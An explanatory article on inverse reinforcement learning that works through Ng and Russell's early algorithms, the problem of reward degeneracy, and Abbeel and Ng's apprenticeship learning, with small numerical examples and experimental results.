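# Inverse reinforcement learning, and why maximising a learned reward leads to edge cases

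## What inverse reinforcement learning is and what it is meant to solve

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour. Given a record of someone doing a task, such as driving home, a program infers a reward function that would explain what they did. A reward function assigns a number to each situation, with higher numbers for better ones. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and the program searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. This works well for chess, where the reward is easy to write down: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, contrast chess with a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. People do these tasks daily, but it is unclear what rewards a programmer should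 write down for them.

### The Markov decision process

Both methods usually start by modelling the task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. Suppose a driver leaves the office and can take either the main road or a back lane. The states are the office, the main road, the lane, a traffic jam and home. The actions are the two turns available at the office. The transition probabilities are the chances of reaching each state next. The main road leads straight home on eight evenings in ten and into the jam on the other two. The lane always leads home, and the jam eventually does too. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the driver got there.

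The rewards here are 0 at the office, −1 on the main road, −2 in the narrow lane, −4 in the jam and 10 at home, where the task ends. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for every step the driver waits for it. Here γ is 0.9. Teaching notes from the University of British Columbia give one reason for discounting: "tomorrow you might die". Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task never ends.

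A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward that the driver can expect from that state onwards, and the Bellman equation ties each state's value to the values of its successors:

V(s) = R(s) + γ·E[V(s′)]

R(s) is the reward in the present state s, s′ is the next state, and E stands for the average over the possible next states, weighted by their odds. With the numbers above, one can work backwards from home:

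- Home: 10
- Jam: −4 + 0.9 × 10 = 5
- Main road: −1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5) = 7.1
- Lane: −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7

An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value in every state. In this town it takes the main road, which is better by a tenth of a point. Real problems have far more states, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe a situation, so much of the field's work goes into approximating V.

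### The inverse problem

In inverse reinforcement learning, the rewards are hidden. An observer who knows the roads and the odds of a jam sees the driver take the main road evening after evening, and must work out which rewards would make that the best choice. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, posed the general problem in 1998 as finding the reward function that an agent is optimising, given its behaviour and a model of its environment. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) sets out a formal version, in which the learner receives a Markov decision process with the reward missing and a set of trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. The learner must return the reward that best explains the trajectories.

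Most algorithms do this in a loop, which Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) reduce to two alternating steps in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. One step adjusts the estimated reward to better explain the demonstrations, and the other finds the best policy under the new estimate. The loop stops when neither the estimate nor the policy changes much. This takes a lot of computation because every pass includes a reinforcement learning problem.

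Suppose the observer in the example knows the rewards for the jam and for home, and has to infer only those for the main road and the lane. The driver's choice then implies that the main road's reward exceeds the lane's by at least 0.9. The true gap is 1, but a gap of 3 or 30 would fit every evening's drive just as well. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch credit Russell's 1998 paper with the general point that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. Russell and Andrew Ng later called this ambiguity degeneracy.

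Researchers in other fields had already studied related questions. Control theorists trace theirs to work by Rudolf Kalman in 1964, and from the 1980s economists used dynamic discrete choice models to estimate people's preferences from sequences of choices. Rawat and Rust show that some of the standard models in economics and IRL are nearly the same mathematically, but economists mostly want to predict how people would respond to a new tax or price, while machine learning researchers mostly want a machine that can do the task.

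Ng and Russell had two kinds of aim in their 2000 paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. One was scientific, to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give foraging bees and singing songbirds as examples. A biologist can guess that a bee weighs nectar against distance and danger, but doesn't know the relative weights. IRL offers a way to estimate them from the bee's flights.

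The other, practical aim was to teach machines skills that people can demonstrate more easily than they can specify. Arora and Doshi give the example of a car merging onto a crowded motorway. A designer might give +1 for each action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the traffic and −1 for each that does the reverse. This leaves out the distance to the cars in front and behind, so the designer has to add a term for it and then balance the two. Jordan Alexander, in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, mentions how awkward it is to decide exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. Recorded driving already contains such trade-offs, which the drivers made without having to assign numbers to them.

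### Copying, comparing and inferring

Behavioural cloning is a simpler way to use the same recordings. It trains a policy to copy the action the demonstrator took in each state, and needs no reward or model of the environment. Its best-known weakness is covariate shift. A small error takes the learner into a state slightly unlike those in the recordings, where it makes a larger error, and the errors build until it reaches states the demonstrator never visited. Gammelli and colleagues describe a remedy in which the learner acts, the demonstrator labels the states it reached with the right actions, and the learner is retrained on the larger set. This works well in many tasks but takes more of the demonstrator's time.

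The same textbook compares the two approaches using a robot that must cross a city quickly. A cloned policy may reproduce a right turn at a particular junction but have no example to follow at a junction the demonstrations didn't include. An IRL learner looks for features, which are measured properties that the reward depends on, such as speed limits and the number of stop signs. It can then plan a route along streets that no demonstrator used.

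People can also supply judgements instead of demonstrations. In preference comparison, a person picks the better of two outputs, such as two clips of a simulated robot or two chatbot answers, and the learner fits a reward function that gives the preferred output the higher score. The person doesn't need to be able to perform the task. As Alexander points out, people can easily tell whether a simulated figure is running properly, though hardly anyone could specify the movements of its joints. Leike and colleagues, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), treat IRL as one of a wider family of methods that learn rewards from human feedback, and they object to its assumption that people simply act on their own reward while the machine watches. Someone who wants coffee at eight every morning can communicate this better by saying so than by making coffee at eight for several days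 and hoping the machine notices.

Comparisons and demonstrations provide different evidence, but a machine can learn a reward from either and then maximise it. Behavioural cloning does not learn a reward. This limits what one can do with a cloned policy, and it also means that an optimiser has no score to increase.

### Why a reward was expected to transfer

Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", and the commuting example shows why. If roadworks raise the chance of a jam on the main road from two in ten to five in ten, the value of the main road falls to 5.75, while the lane stays at 7. The lane is now the better route, though the driver's preferences haven't changed. A cloned policy still takes the main road, but a learner with the right reward and the new odds recalculates and takes the lane.

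This argument can fail if the learner has inferred the wrong reward. A learner that had inferred a gap of 3 between the main road and the lane would have matched every earlier drive, but it would stay in the traffic after the roadworks, because any gap above 2.25 favours the main road even at the new odds. Rawat and Rust describe the same failure in a self-driving car. If the reward it learned in city traffic reflects facts about the city as well as the drivers' preferences, the car may do well there and badly on country roads. The review *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) states that a learned reward transfers only if it has captured a stable preference, rather than local congestion or a quirk of the sensors.

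A learned reward is not guaranteed to lead to the right policy after even a slight change in the environment's transition probabilities or the discount factor. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves this for a wide class of assumptions about how behaviour arises from reward.

More varied evidence narrows the range of possible rewards. If the observer also sees the driver switch to the lane during the roadworks, the gap must lie between 0.9 and 2.25, which rules out the rewards that would have kept the learner in the jam. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows more generally that, under certain conditions, demonstrations from two experts who share a reward but work in sufficiently different environments yield a reward that transfers to any environment. With a single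 expert, the paper's conditions cover only local changes to the environment.

In practice, learned rewards have transferred often enough to justify some of the original optimism. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Fu, Luo and Levine designed a method that tries to separate the reward from the dynamics of the training environment. They tested it on a simulated four-legged "ant" and then disabled two of its legs. An ant trained with an earlier imitation method failed completely, but with the reward from the new method, the damaged ant learned a different, crawling gait. Another team, working with Google Maps data, fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Rawat and Rust believe this is the largest published real-world use of IRL.

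### From a technique to a proposal for AI in general

If a machine can learn what drivers want from their driving, perhaps it can learn what people want from what they do. By the 2010s Russell was arguing for something like this as a foundation for AI as a whole. He worried about the standard approach, in which designers write down an objective and a capable machine pursues it even where they forgot to mention something. Slides from a talk, put online by the Future of Life Institute (2017), contain an early version of his alternative under the heading "Three simple ideas". His 2019 book *Human Compatible* gives the later wording, which *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* repeats. Russell proposes that the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, that it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and that the ultimate source of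 information about them is human behaviour.

IRL is relevant to the third principle because it is the existing technique for inferring preferences from behaviour. Russell relies on it because people may not be able to articulate everything they value, so a machine that depends on their stated values will work from an incomplete list. The second principle goes beyond ordinary IRL, which usually produces a single best estimate of the reward for the machine to maximise as though that estimate were certain. Russell and others later developed the version that keeps uncertainty about the reward into what they call assistance games.

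In the simple version, a machine observes people, infers one reward and maximises it. Nobody has to write the goal down, but the machine is still maximising a reward. Gammelli and colleagues warn that optimisation can exploit a hand-written reward in ways its designer never wanted, and the same can happen with a reward learned from data. A close fit to the data does not prevent this by itself. Arora and Doshi note that two reward functions that differ only for some states and actions can produce considerably different behaviour. Even a reward that fits every demonstration may go wrong when maximised, because demonstrations come from the situations people ordinarily get into, while an optimiser looks for the highest score among all the situations it can bring about, most of which no demonstrator has shown it. In 2016, Jessica Taylor and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,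 a nonprofit in Berkeley, argued that what the optimiser finds there is likely to be strange.

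## The first algorithms: Ng and Russell's grid world and mountain car

In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first algorithms for choosing a reward to fit demonstrated behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* starts with a theorem that describes every reward consistent with a demonstrated policy. Far too many rewards qualify, and some are useless, so the rest of the paper is largely about how to choose among them. Its test problems are small enough to follow that choice in detail.

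### Which rewards make a policy optimal

The task has N states, and the reward depends only on the state, so R is a list of N numbers. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a walk-through of the paper, Vaidyanath explains that this keeps the mathematics simple and that the extension to rewards for actions is easy. Each action a has a transition matrix P_a. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that taking action a in state i leads to state j, so every row sums to 1. The learner knows these matrices, the discount factor γ, and the demonstrator's whole policy, including what the demonstrator would do in states they rarely reach.

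Ng and Russell assume that the demonstrator takes the same action, a1, in every state. This doesn't limit the demonstrator's behaviour, because actions can be labelled differently in each state. If the demonstrator turns left at one junction and right at the next, a1 can mean the left turn at the first junction and the right turn at the second.

The derivation has three steps. The first applies the Bellman equation to all the states at once:

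V = R + γP_a1·V

Moving the V terms to one side gives (I − γP_a1)V = R, where I is the identity matrix, and therefore

V = (I − γP_a1)^(-1) R

The inverse always exists because γ is below 1, and it equals the infinite sum I + γP_a1 + γ²P_a1² + …. Its entry in row i and column j is the expected number of visits the demonstrator makes to state j when starting from state i, with later visits discounted. Multiplying by R adds up the rewards from those visits.

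The second step asks whether the demonstrator could do better by deviating once. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and then going back to the demonstrated policy:

Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ·(average of V over the states that a leads to)

A policy is optimal exactly when no such deviation would improve on it in any state. When we compare Q(s, a1) with Q(s, a), R(s) cancels because the demonstrator receives it whichever action they take, and the positive factor γ drops out. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the remaining condition as P_a1·V ≥ P_a·V for every other action a. This means a1 must lead to states at least as valuable, on average, as those any other action leads to.

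The third step substitutes the formula for V from the first:

(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)^(-1) R ≥ 0 for every action a other than a1

Reading the theorem's formula from right to left, R lists the rewards, the inverse matrix converts them into long-run values, and the difference P_a1 − P_a compares where the two actions lead. Each row of the result corresponds to one state, so N states and k actions give N(k − 1) inequalities. A reward makes the demonstrated policy optimal if and only if it satisfies them all. If every inequality is strict, the demonstrated policy is the only optimal one.

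### Two rooms

A small example shows how little the inequalities can constrain the reward. A house has two rooms, A and B, and in each room the demonstrator can stay or switch. The demonstrator switches from A to B and then stays in B, so a1 means "switch" in room A and "stay" in room B, and the other action, a2, means the reverse. Taking a1 always leads to B, so both rows of P_a1 are (0, 1). Taking a2 always leads to A, so both rows of P_a2 are (1, 0).

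With γ = 0.9, the inverse matrix has the rows (1, 9) and (0, 10). A demonstrator who starts in A spends one step there and then 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9 discounted steps in B. One who starts in B spends 10 discounted steps there. If the rewards are r_A and r_B, the values are:

- V(A) = r_A + 9r_B
- V(B) = 10r_B

The theorem requires V(B) − V(A) ≥ 0 in both rows. This difference equals r_B − r_A, so the condition reduces to r_B ≥ r_A.

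This condition is sensible, since someone who walks to B and stays there presumably likes it at least as much as A. But many rewards satisfy it, including 0 for A and 0.1 for B, −1 for A and 1 for B, and −5 for A and −4 for B. The last of these describes a person who dislikes both rooms. The demonstrator's behaviour therefore doesn't show whether they are seeking out B or getting away from A.

### Degeneracy

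Some rewards satisfy the condition whatever the demonstrator does. If R is zero everywhere, for example, the left-hand side of every inequality is zero. Every action then earns the same total reward, so any behaviour is optimal.

Every constant reward also passes, for the same reason. If each state gives reward c, each state has the value c/(1 − γ), which is 10c in the two-room house, so it makes no difference where an action leads. The rows of P_a1 and P_a each sum to 1, so multiplying P_a1 − P_a by a list of identical values gives zero.

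This ambiguity, which Ng and Russell call degeneracy, goes well beyond constant rewards. If a reward passes, so does the result of multiplying it by a positive number or adding a constant to every state. The sum of two passing rewards also passes. A learner could solve the problem as Russell first posed it by returning zero for every state, without learning anything.

Requiring the demonstrated policy to be the only optimal one rules out zero and the other constant rewards. Vaidyanath explains that this achieves little, because rewards arbitrarily close to zero still qualify, such as r_A = 0 and r_B = 0.000001 in the two-room house. The requirement can also exclude the true reward. If two actions are equally good under that reward and the demonstrator happens to take one of them, their policy is optimal but not uniquely so.

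### Choosing among the survivors

The inequalities are linear in R, so linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints, can find rewards that satisfy them. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, a lecture at Brown University, points out that even with no objective the method would return some reward that satisfies the inequalities, quite possibly zero. Ng and Russell therefore needed to choose a quantity to maximise.

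They chose the gap between the demonstrated action and the next best one, added up over all states:

sum over s of [Q(s, a1) − the largest Q(s, a) among the other actions]

A reward scores well here if a single departure from the demonstrated policy would be costly. Without a limit this objective has no maximum, because doubling the reward doubles every gap, so Ng and Russell require each state's reward to lie between −Rmax and Rmax. They also subtract a penalty for the total size of the rewards, on the view that small rewards make for a simpler explanation. Fischer (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives the full programme:

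Maximise: sum over i of min over a ≠ a1 of {(P_a1(i) − P_a(i))(I − γP_a1)^(-1) R} − λ‖R‖₁

Subject to: (P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)^(-1) R ≥ 0 for all a ≠ a1, and |R_i| ≤ Rmax for every state i

P_a(i) is row i of the matrix P_a, and ‖R‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the rewards. In each state, the minimum selects the next-best action after a1. The minimum and the absolute values are not linear, but adding a few variables turns them into linear constraints, so the problem stays easy to solve even with many states.

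The number λ (lambda) sets the weight of the penalty. Penalising absolute values rather than squares tends to make many rewards exactly zero, so only a few states carry any reward, as The Gradient describes it. As λ rises, the optimal reward gets simpler, and above a threshold λ0 it is zero everywhere. Just below the threshold, it is still a definite distance from zero. Ng and Russell suggest setting λ just under λ0, which gives the simplest reward that is not zero everywhere.

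The jump at λ0 occurs because doubling R doubles both the gaps and the penalty. If some reward has gaps that outweigh its penalty, scaling it up improves the score until one of its values reaches the bound, Rmax. If no reward has such gaps, the best choice is zero. The programmer therefore sets the size of the learned reward by picking Rmax, and the demonstrator has no influence on it.

### The programme in the two-room house

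In room A, the gap between the demonstrated action and the alternative is 0.9 × (V(B) − V(A)), or 0.9(r_B − r_A). The gap in room B is the same. With rewards bounded by 1, the learner therefore maximises

1.8(r_B − r_A) − λ(|r_A| + |r_B|)

(The matrix form of the programme leaves out the common factor γ. That would change the 1.8 here to 2 and move the threshold by the same amount.)

Raising r_B or lowering r_A from zero gains 1.8 per unit, minus a penalty of λ per unit. If λ is below 1.8, the best answer puts both rewards at their bounds, with r_A = −1 and r_B = +1. If λ is above 1.8, both rewards are zero. At exactly 1.8, a range of answers ties.

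Suppose the demonstrator's true rewards are 0 for A and 0.1 for B, which is a mild preference for B. Another demonstrator has a strong preference, with rewards of −1 and +1. The two behave identically, so the programme returns (−1, +1) for both, and no setting of λ makes it return a mild preference.

This does no harm while the house stays as it is, since the learner goes to B and stays there, as either demonstrator would. But suppose someone installs a turnstile that charges for each passage from A to B. Before the charge, moving to B for good gains 9(r_B − r_A) over remaining in A. The mild demonstrator would accept a charge of up to 0.9, while a machine maximising the learned reward would accept up to 18 on the same scale. The learned reward correctly ranks B above A but overstates the mild demonstrator's preference by a factor of 20.

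### Large state spaces and linear features

A list with one reward per state is no use when the state is a continuous quantity such as a car's position. For such tasks Ng and Russell build the reward from features:

R(s) = α_1φ_1(s) + α_2φ_2(s) + … + α_dφ_d(s)

The programmer supplies the feature functions φ_1 to φ_d, and the learner finds only the weights α_1 to α_d. Values add up in the same way as rewards. If V_i is the value the demonstrated policy would have if the reward were φ_i alone, then V = α_1V_1 + … + α_dV_d. The learner can compute each V_i once, and then every condition on the reward is a linear condition on the weights.

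Two difficulties remain. There is now one set of inequalities for each of infinitely many states, so the algorithm checks them only at a large, finite sample. And the chosen features may be unable to express any reward, apart from zero, that makes the demonstrated policy optimal. Ng and Russell therefore allow violations at a price. For each sampled state they take the difference x between the expected value after a1 and the expected value after the best alternative, and they score it with the function

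p(x) = x if x ≥ 0, and p(x) = 2x if x < 0

The programme maximises the sum of these scores with every weight between −1 and 1. Fischer notes that the factor of 2 was a heuristic choice. A violation counts double, but the reward with the highest total can still include one. Suppose there are two sampled states and two candidate rewards. The first candidate makes the demonstrator right by 0.4 in each state, for a score of 0.8. The second makes them right by 3 in one state and wrong by 1 in the other, for a score of 3 − 2 = 1. The second candidate scores higher, even though it implies that the demonstrator made a mistake.

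Features also extend the reward to states that no one has demonstrated. If the learner has fitted a positive weight on temperature to one room at 18 degrees and another at 22, the same weight gives a score to a room at 60.

### Learning from recorded trajectories

The third algorithm works from a set of recorded trajectories, so the learner doesn't need to know the whole policy. It doesn't need the transition matrices either, but it must be able to simulate the task and find the best policy for any reward it proposes. All trajectories begin from one start state, s0. If the task has several possible starts, s0 can be a dummy state that leads to each of them with the right probability.

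For a single trajectory s0, s1, s2, …, the estimated value of feature i is

φ_i(s0) + γφ_i(s1) + γ²φ_i(s2) + …

With several trajectories, the learner averages. The weighted sum of these estimates gives the value of a policy under any set of weights. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Estimate the feature values of the demonstrator's policy, and of one randomly chosen policy.
2. Find the weights, each between −1 and 1, that maximise the total of p(demonstrator's value − other policy's value) over all the other policies collected so far.
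3. Find the best policy under the resulting reward and add it to the collection.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the reward is satisfactory.

In the two-room house, suppose the two features mark which room the person is in, and the person starts in A. The demonstrator's discounted count is 1 for room A and 9 for room B. Suppose the random policy is to stay in A for ever, which gives counts of 10 and 0. The demonstrator's value minus the random policy's is −9α_A + 9α_B, so the best weights are −1 for A and +1 for B. This is the same extreme answer the first algorithm gave, but it now comes from a single recorded walk. The best policy under those weights is to go to B and stay, which matches the demonstrator, so a further pass would add no difference in value to maximise.

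The stopping rule in step 4 is loose, and the method is not guaranteed to converge. Parr says the algorithm "was not very practical/efficient but still important first step". Much of the later work kept the algorithm's two-step loop.

### The experiments

Ng and Russell tested each algorithm on a simulated task whose true reward they knew, so they could compare that reward with the one the algorithm recovered.

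The first was a 5 × 5 grid. The agent starts in the lower-left corner and tries to reach the upper-right one, where the task ends. It can move in the four compass directions, but 30 per cent of the time it moves in a random direction. Only the goal square carries a reward. The learner received the optimal policy and the probabilities of where each move leads. This gave it 75 inequalities, one for each of the three alternatives to the optimal move in each of the 25 squares. As Ng and Russell raised λ, the recovered reward became simpler and came close to the true one, with its peak at the goal. In a later re-implementation on GitHub, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, Shaz-5 also recovered a close approximation of the reward from a trained agent's policy.

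The grid has a tie of the kind mentioned earlier at its starting corner. The layout is symmetrical about the diagonal from start to goal, so moving up and moving right are equally good there, but a policy must specify one. Under the true reward, the gap between the two moves is zero, so any reward that makes the chosen move better than the other scores higher at that square. The size penalty works against such rewards. It also suited this task because it favours rewards concentrated in a few states, and the true reward was in exactly one.

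The second task was the mountain car, a standard test problem in reinforcement learning. A car sits in a valley with an engine too weak to drive straight up the slope, so it must first back up the opposite side to gain speed. The true reward is −1 for every step until the car reaches the top. The state consists of position and velocity, both continuous. Ng and Russell let the learned reward depend on position alone and built it from 26 evenly spaced Gaussian (bell-shaped) functions. According to *IRL Experiment on Mountain Car*, another re-implementation, they divided the state space into 120 × 120 cells to model the car's movement, and checked the conditions at 5,000 states. The recovered reward had the structure of the true one, with the top of the hill standing out.

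In a second version, they moved the reward to a stretch around the bottom of the valley, so the best policy was to get there quickly and park. The learner again put the main peak in the right place, but it also produced a spurious bump at the right-hand end of the track. From some starting states, the car was already moving too fast to avoid running off that end. The demonstrated policy therefore visited a region the demonstrator did not want to be in, and the fitted reward there reflected the car's physics.

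In the third task, Ng and Russell tested the algorithm for recorded trajectories on a continuous version of the grid. The agent moves around a 1-by-1 square, and each action carries it 0.2 in the chosen direction, with some noise. The true reward is 1 inside the small square where both coordinates are between 0.8 and 1, and 0 everywhere else. The agent can stay in the small square and keep collecting reward. The features were two-dimensional Gaussian functions spread over the area. The best policy under the fitted reward typically chose a different action from the true optimal policy in 3 to 10 per cent of cases. Yet after about 15 rounds, Ng and Russell found no significant difference in how much true reward the two policies earned.

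Only that last comparison bears on maximising a learned reward, because it measures the resulting behaviour against the real goal. The learner passed with a reward that was only roughly right, but it was tested in the same square the demonstrator had moved in, under the same rules of movement. None of the three experiments changed the environment after learning, so they did not test the claim that a reward transfers better than a policy.

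### A later test of the linear programme

Twenty-four years later, the economist Colleen O'Briant tested the method on true rewards that suited it less well. *The Econometrics of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (O'Briant, 2024) used 5 × 5 grids in which groups of squares share a reward, and gave the learner recorded trajectories of ten steps each. This version of the programme compares how often the demonstrator and the learner's simulated agent visit each group, discounting later visits, and accumulates the difference over successive rounds. With a size penalty of 1.2, the method can return only three values for a group: 1 if the accumulated difference exceeds 1.2, −1 if it is below −1.2, and 0 in between.

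In one grid, the true rewards for five groups of squares were 1, 0.36, 0.36, 0.33 and −1. The learner returned 1, 0, 0, 0 and −1. O'Briant describes this as a good estimate rounded to the nearest whole number, and it is good enough for some purposes because it identifies the best and worst squares. But it treats squares worth about a third of the maximum as worth nothing, so a machine using this reward would give up any number of them for a slightly better chance at the top square.

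The demonstrator in that trial always chose its actions on purpose, though how attractive each action was varied randomly from step to step. O'Briant also ran trials with the kind of randomness in Ng and Russell's grid, where a "wind" moves the agent at random 30 per cent of the time. The results were worse, and more data did not steadily improve them. In a grid where the centre was worth 1, the squares to its left and right 0.95, and all the others −1, the average estimate for the left and right squares was 0.05 from 100 observed steps, 0.55 from 500 and 0.10 from 1,000.

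O'Briant traces this to the demonstrations. Under wind, the best policy is to head for the centre and stay there, whether the squares beside it are worth 0.95 or much less. The remaining moves are random and contain no information about which action would have been second best. O'Briant also multiplied the rewards in a grid of the same shape, from (1, 0.5, 0) to (2, 1, 0) and then (10, 5, 0), and the agent's behaviour did not change. This repeats the two-room result on a larger grid. Demonstrations contain more information about the rewards when the demonstrator's mistakes depend on how much reward is at stake, and later methods use this.

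Another of O'Briant's grids shows how much the theorem relies on correct transition probabilities. It has one square worth 50 and another worth 100, both close to a cliff of squares worth −1,000. With no wind, the agent collects the 50 on its way to the 100. With wind 30 per cent of the time, it mostly skips the 50 to avoid being blown over the edge. At 50 per cent, it gives up on both squares and stays on the far side of the board. An observer who did not know about the wind would conclude that the agent preferred the far side for its own sake.

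### What the tie-breakers assume

If the demonstrator acts optimally and the model of the task is correct, the true reward lies in the set the theorem describes. Which reward is chosen from that set depends on two preferences that Ng and Russell added, one for rewards that separate the demonstrated policy from other policies as widely as possible and one for rewards that are small and sparse. They called these "natural heuristics" and acknowledged that others might be useful.

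Both preferences are reasonable. With a wide gap, small errors in the estimated values will not change which action comes out best. A sparse reward is easier to interpret, and many tasks have a single goal. If the aim is to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour in the same environment, it hardly matters which of the surviving rewards the learner picks, as long as it makes the demonstrated policy clearly the best.

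But neither preference is evidence about what the demonstrator wants. People often choose between options they value almost equally, and the first heuristic still selects a reward that makes the chosen option much better. People also care about many things at once, and the second heuristic drops any minor concern that adds more to the penalty than to the gap. In the two-room house, the demonstration established only that r_B is at least r_A. The claims that B is as good as a room can be and that A is as bad as a room can be came entirely from the objective and the bound.

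The learner in effect looks for a simple reward function that separates the demonstrated behaviour as far as possible from everything else. This is an efficient way to distinguish the demonstrator's policy, and in these experiments optimising the learned reward produced no odd behaviour. There was little opportunity for any, because in the small grid the learner knew the right action for every square, and in the larger tasks the programmer had chosen features that covered a bounded space evenly. An agent that can reach states outside the demonstrations has to rely on the parts of the reward that the tie-breakers filled in.

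As Vaidyanath summarises it, Ng and Russell's list of unfinished work included finding rewards that are easy to learn from as well as small, and methods that allow for noise in the demonstrator's senses and choices. For behaviour far from optimal, they hoped to find rewards that at least explained it in particular regions of the state space. In Ng's next paper on the subject, published in 2004, he and Pieter Abbeel put less weight on finding the true reward and sought a policy that would perform as well as the demonstrator's.

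## Learning to drive by matching the demonstrator

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) said they could drive but could not confidently specify a reward for driving well. Their method learns from a recording of someone driving and aims to do about as well by that person's standards, even if the learner never identifies them.

### Feature expectations

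As in Ng and Russell's larger tasks, the reward is a weighted sum of k features that the programmer supplies, written R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features and w their weights. Each feature lies between 0 and 1. One might equal 1 whenever the car is in the right-hand lane, and a second whenever it is touching another car. The demonstrator's true weights are unknown, but Abbeel and Ng assume that the absolute values of these weights add up to at most 1.

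The feature expectations of a policy π are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy produces on average:

μ(π) = E[φ(s_0) + γφ(s_1) + γ²φ(s_2) + …]

A policy's feature expectations, μ(π), are a list of k totals, one per feature. The policy's value is the weighted sum of these totals, w·μ(π). Two policies with identical feature expectations therefore have the same value, whatever the weights are.

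In the two-room house, the demonstrator's feature expectations were 1 for room A and 9 for room B. A learner that also produces 1 and 9 earns the same reward as the demonstrator, which is 0.9 if the true rewards are 0 and 0.1, and 8 if they are −1 and +1. Matching these totals therefore doesn't require finding out whether the demonstrator's preference for B is mild or strong, which Ng and Russell's linear programme could not determine.

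An approximate match is nearly as good. Write μ_E for the demonstrator's feature expectations, and suppose the learner's are within a distance ε of them. Then for any weights w of length at most 1,

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| = |w·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, by which the product w·x is never larger than the length of w times the length of x. Weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1 also have length at most 1, so the result covers the true weights. If the learner in the house produces 1.3 and 8.7 instead of 1 and 9, the distance is about 0.42, and no weights of length 1 or less can make the two policies differ in value by more than that.

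### The algorithm

The remaining task is to find a policy with the right totals. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm builds up a collection of policies:

1. Estimate μ_E from the recordings, and start the collection with one random policy.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy in the collection by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is ε or less, stop.
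4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the reward w·φ(s), add it to the collection and return to step 2.

Step 2 is the same calculation that a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, uses to separate two groups of points. Here, one group contains only the demonstrator's feature expectations, and the other contains those of the collected policies. The weights point straight across the widest gap between the two groups. Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler version, the projection method, which needs no special solver.

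When the algorithm stops, for every possible w, at least one policy in the collection does almost as well as the demonstrator. But it may be a different policy for each w, and the true w is still unknown. Abbeel and Ng suggest that either a person inspects the policies and chooses one, or the learner mixes them by drawing one at random before each run and following it for the whole run. With the right probabilities, the mixture's average totals come within ε of μ_E.

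Suppose a demonstrator on an empty motorway spends 60 per cent of the time in the right lane and 40 per cent in the middle. No weights on the two lanes make this split the uniquely best behaviour, because the best policy never leaves whichever lane has the higher weight. The mixture matches the split by combining policies learned from different rewards. It stays in the right lane for the whole run on six runs in ten and in the middle lane on the other four.

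Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the number of features. They also give a number of recordings that is always sufficient:

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

Here δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With 15 features, a 5 per cent chance of failure and a permitted loss of a tenth of the largest possible total reward, the formula gives about 19,000 recordings. This is a worst-case figure, and Abbeel and Ng used only one recording in their driving experiment.

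### The grid and the highway

The first experiment used a grid of 128 × 128 squares, divided into 64 regions of 16 × 16, with one feature per region and rewards in only a few regions. As in Ng and Russell's grid, moves went astray 30 per cent of the time. Abbeel and Ng compared their method with three ways of copying the demonstrator's actions directly. One repeated the demonstrator's action in any square visited in the recordings and moved at random elsewhere. The other two learned a single rule of action for each region. The new method came close to the demonstrator's performance after only a few recordings. The first copying method needed far more, and the other two never reached that level. This is partly because a reward for this grid has 64 numbers, while a policy needs an action for each of 16,384 squares.

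The second experiment was a simulated highway. The learner's car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the traffic, and could steer into any of three lanes or onto the verge on either side. Five features recorded its position across the road, and ten more recorded the distance to the nearest car in its lane, with zero meaning a collision. One author demonstrated each of five driving styles for two minutes. Some styles were deliberately terrible, to test whether the method would copy whatever it was shown.

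After 30 rounds, Abbeel and Ng picked a policy for each of the five styles by inspection. All five policies resembled the demonstrations. The table gives the share of time spent in collision and the weight on collisions in the reward that produced the chosen policy.

| Style | Demonstrator | Learner | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.0767 |
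| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | 0.2340 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −0.1056 |
| Right verge, returning to the road to hit cars | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | 0.1079 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | 0.0094 |

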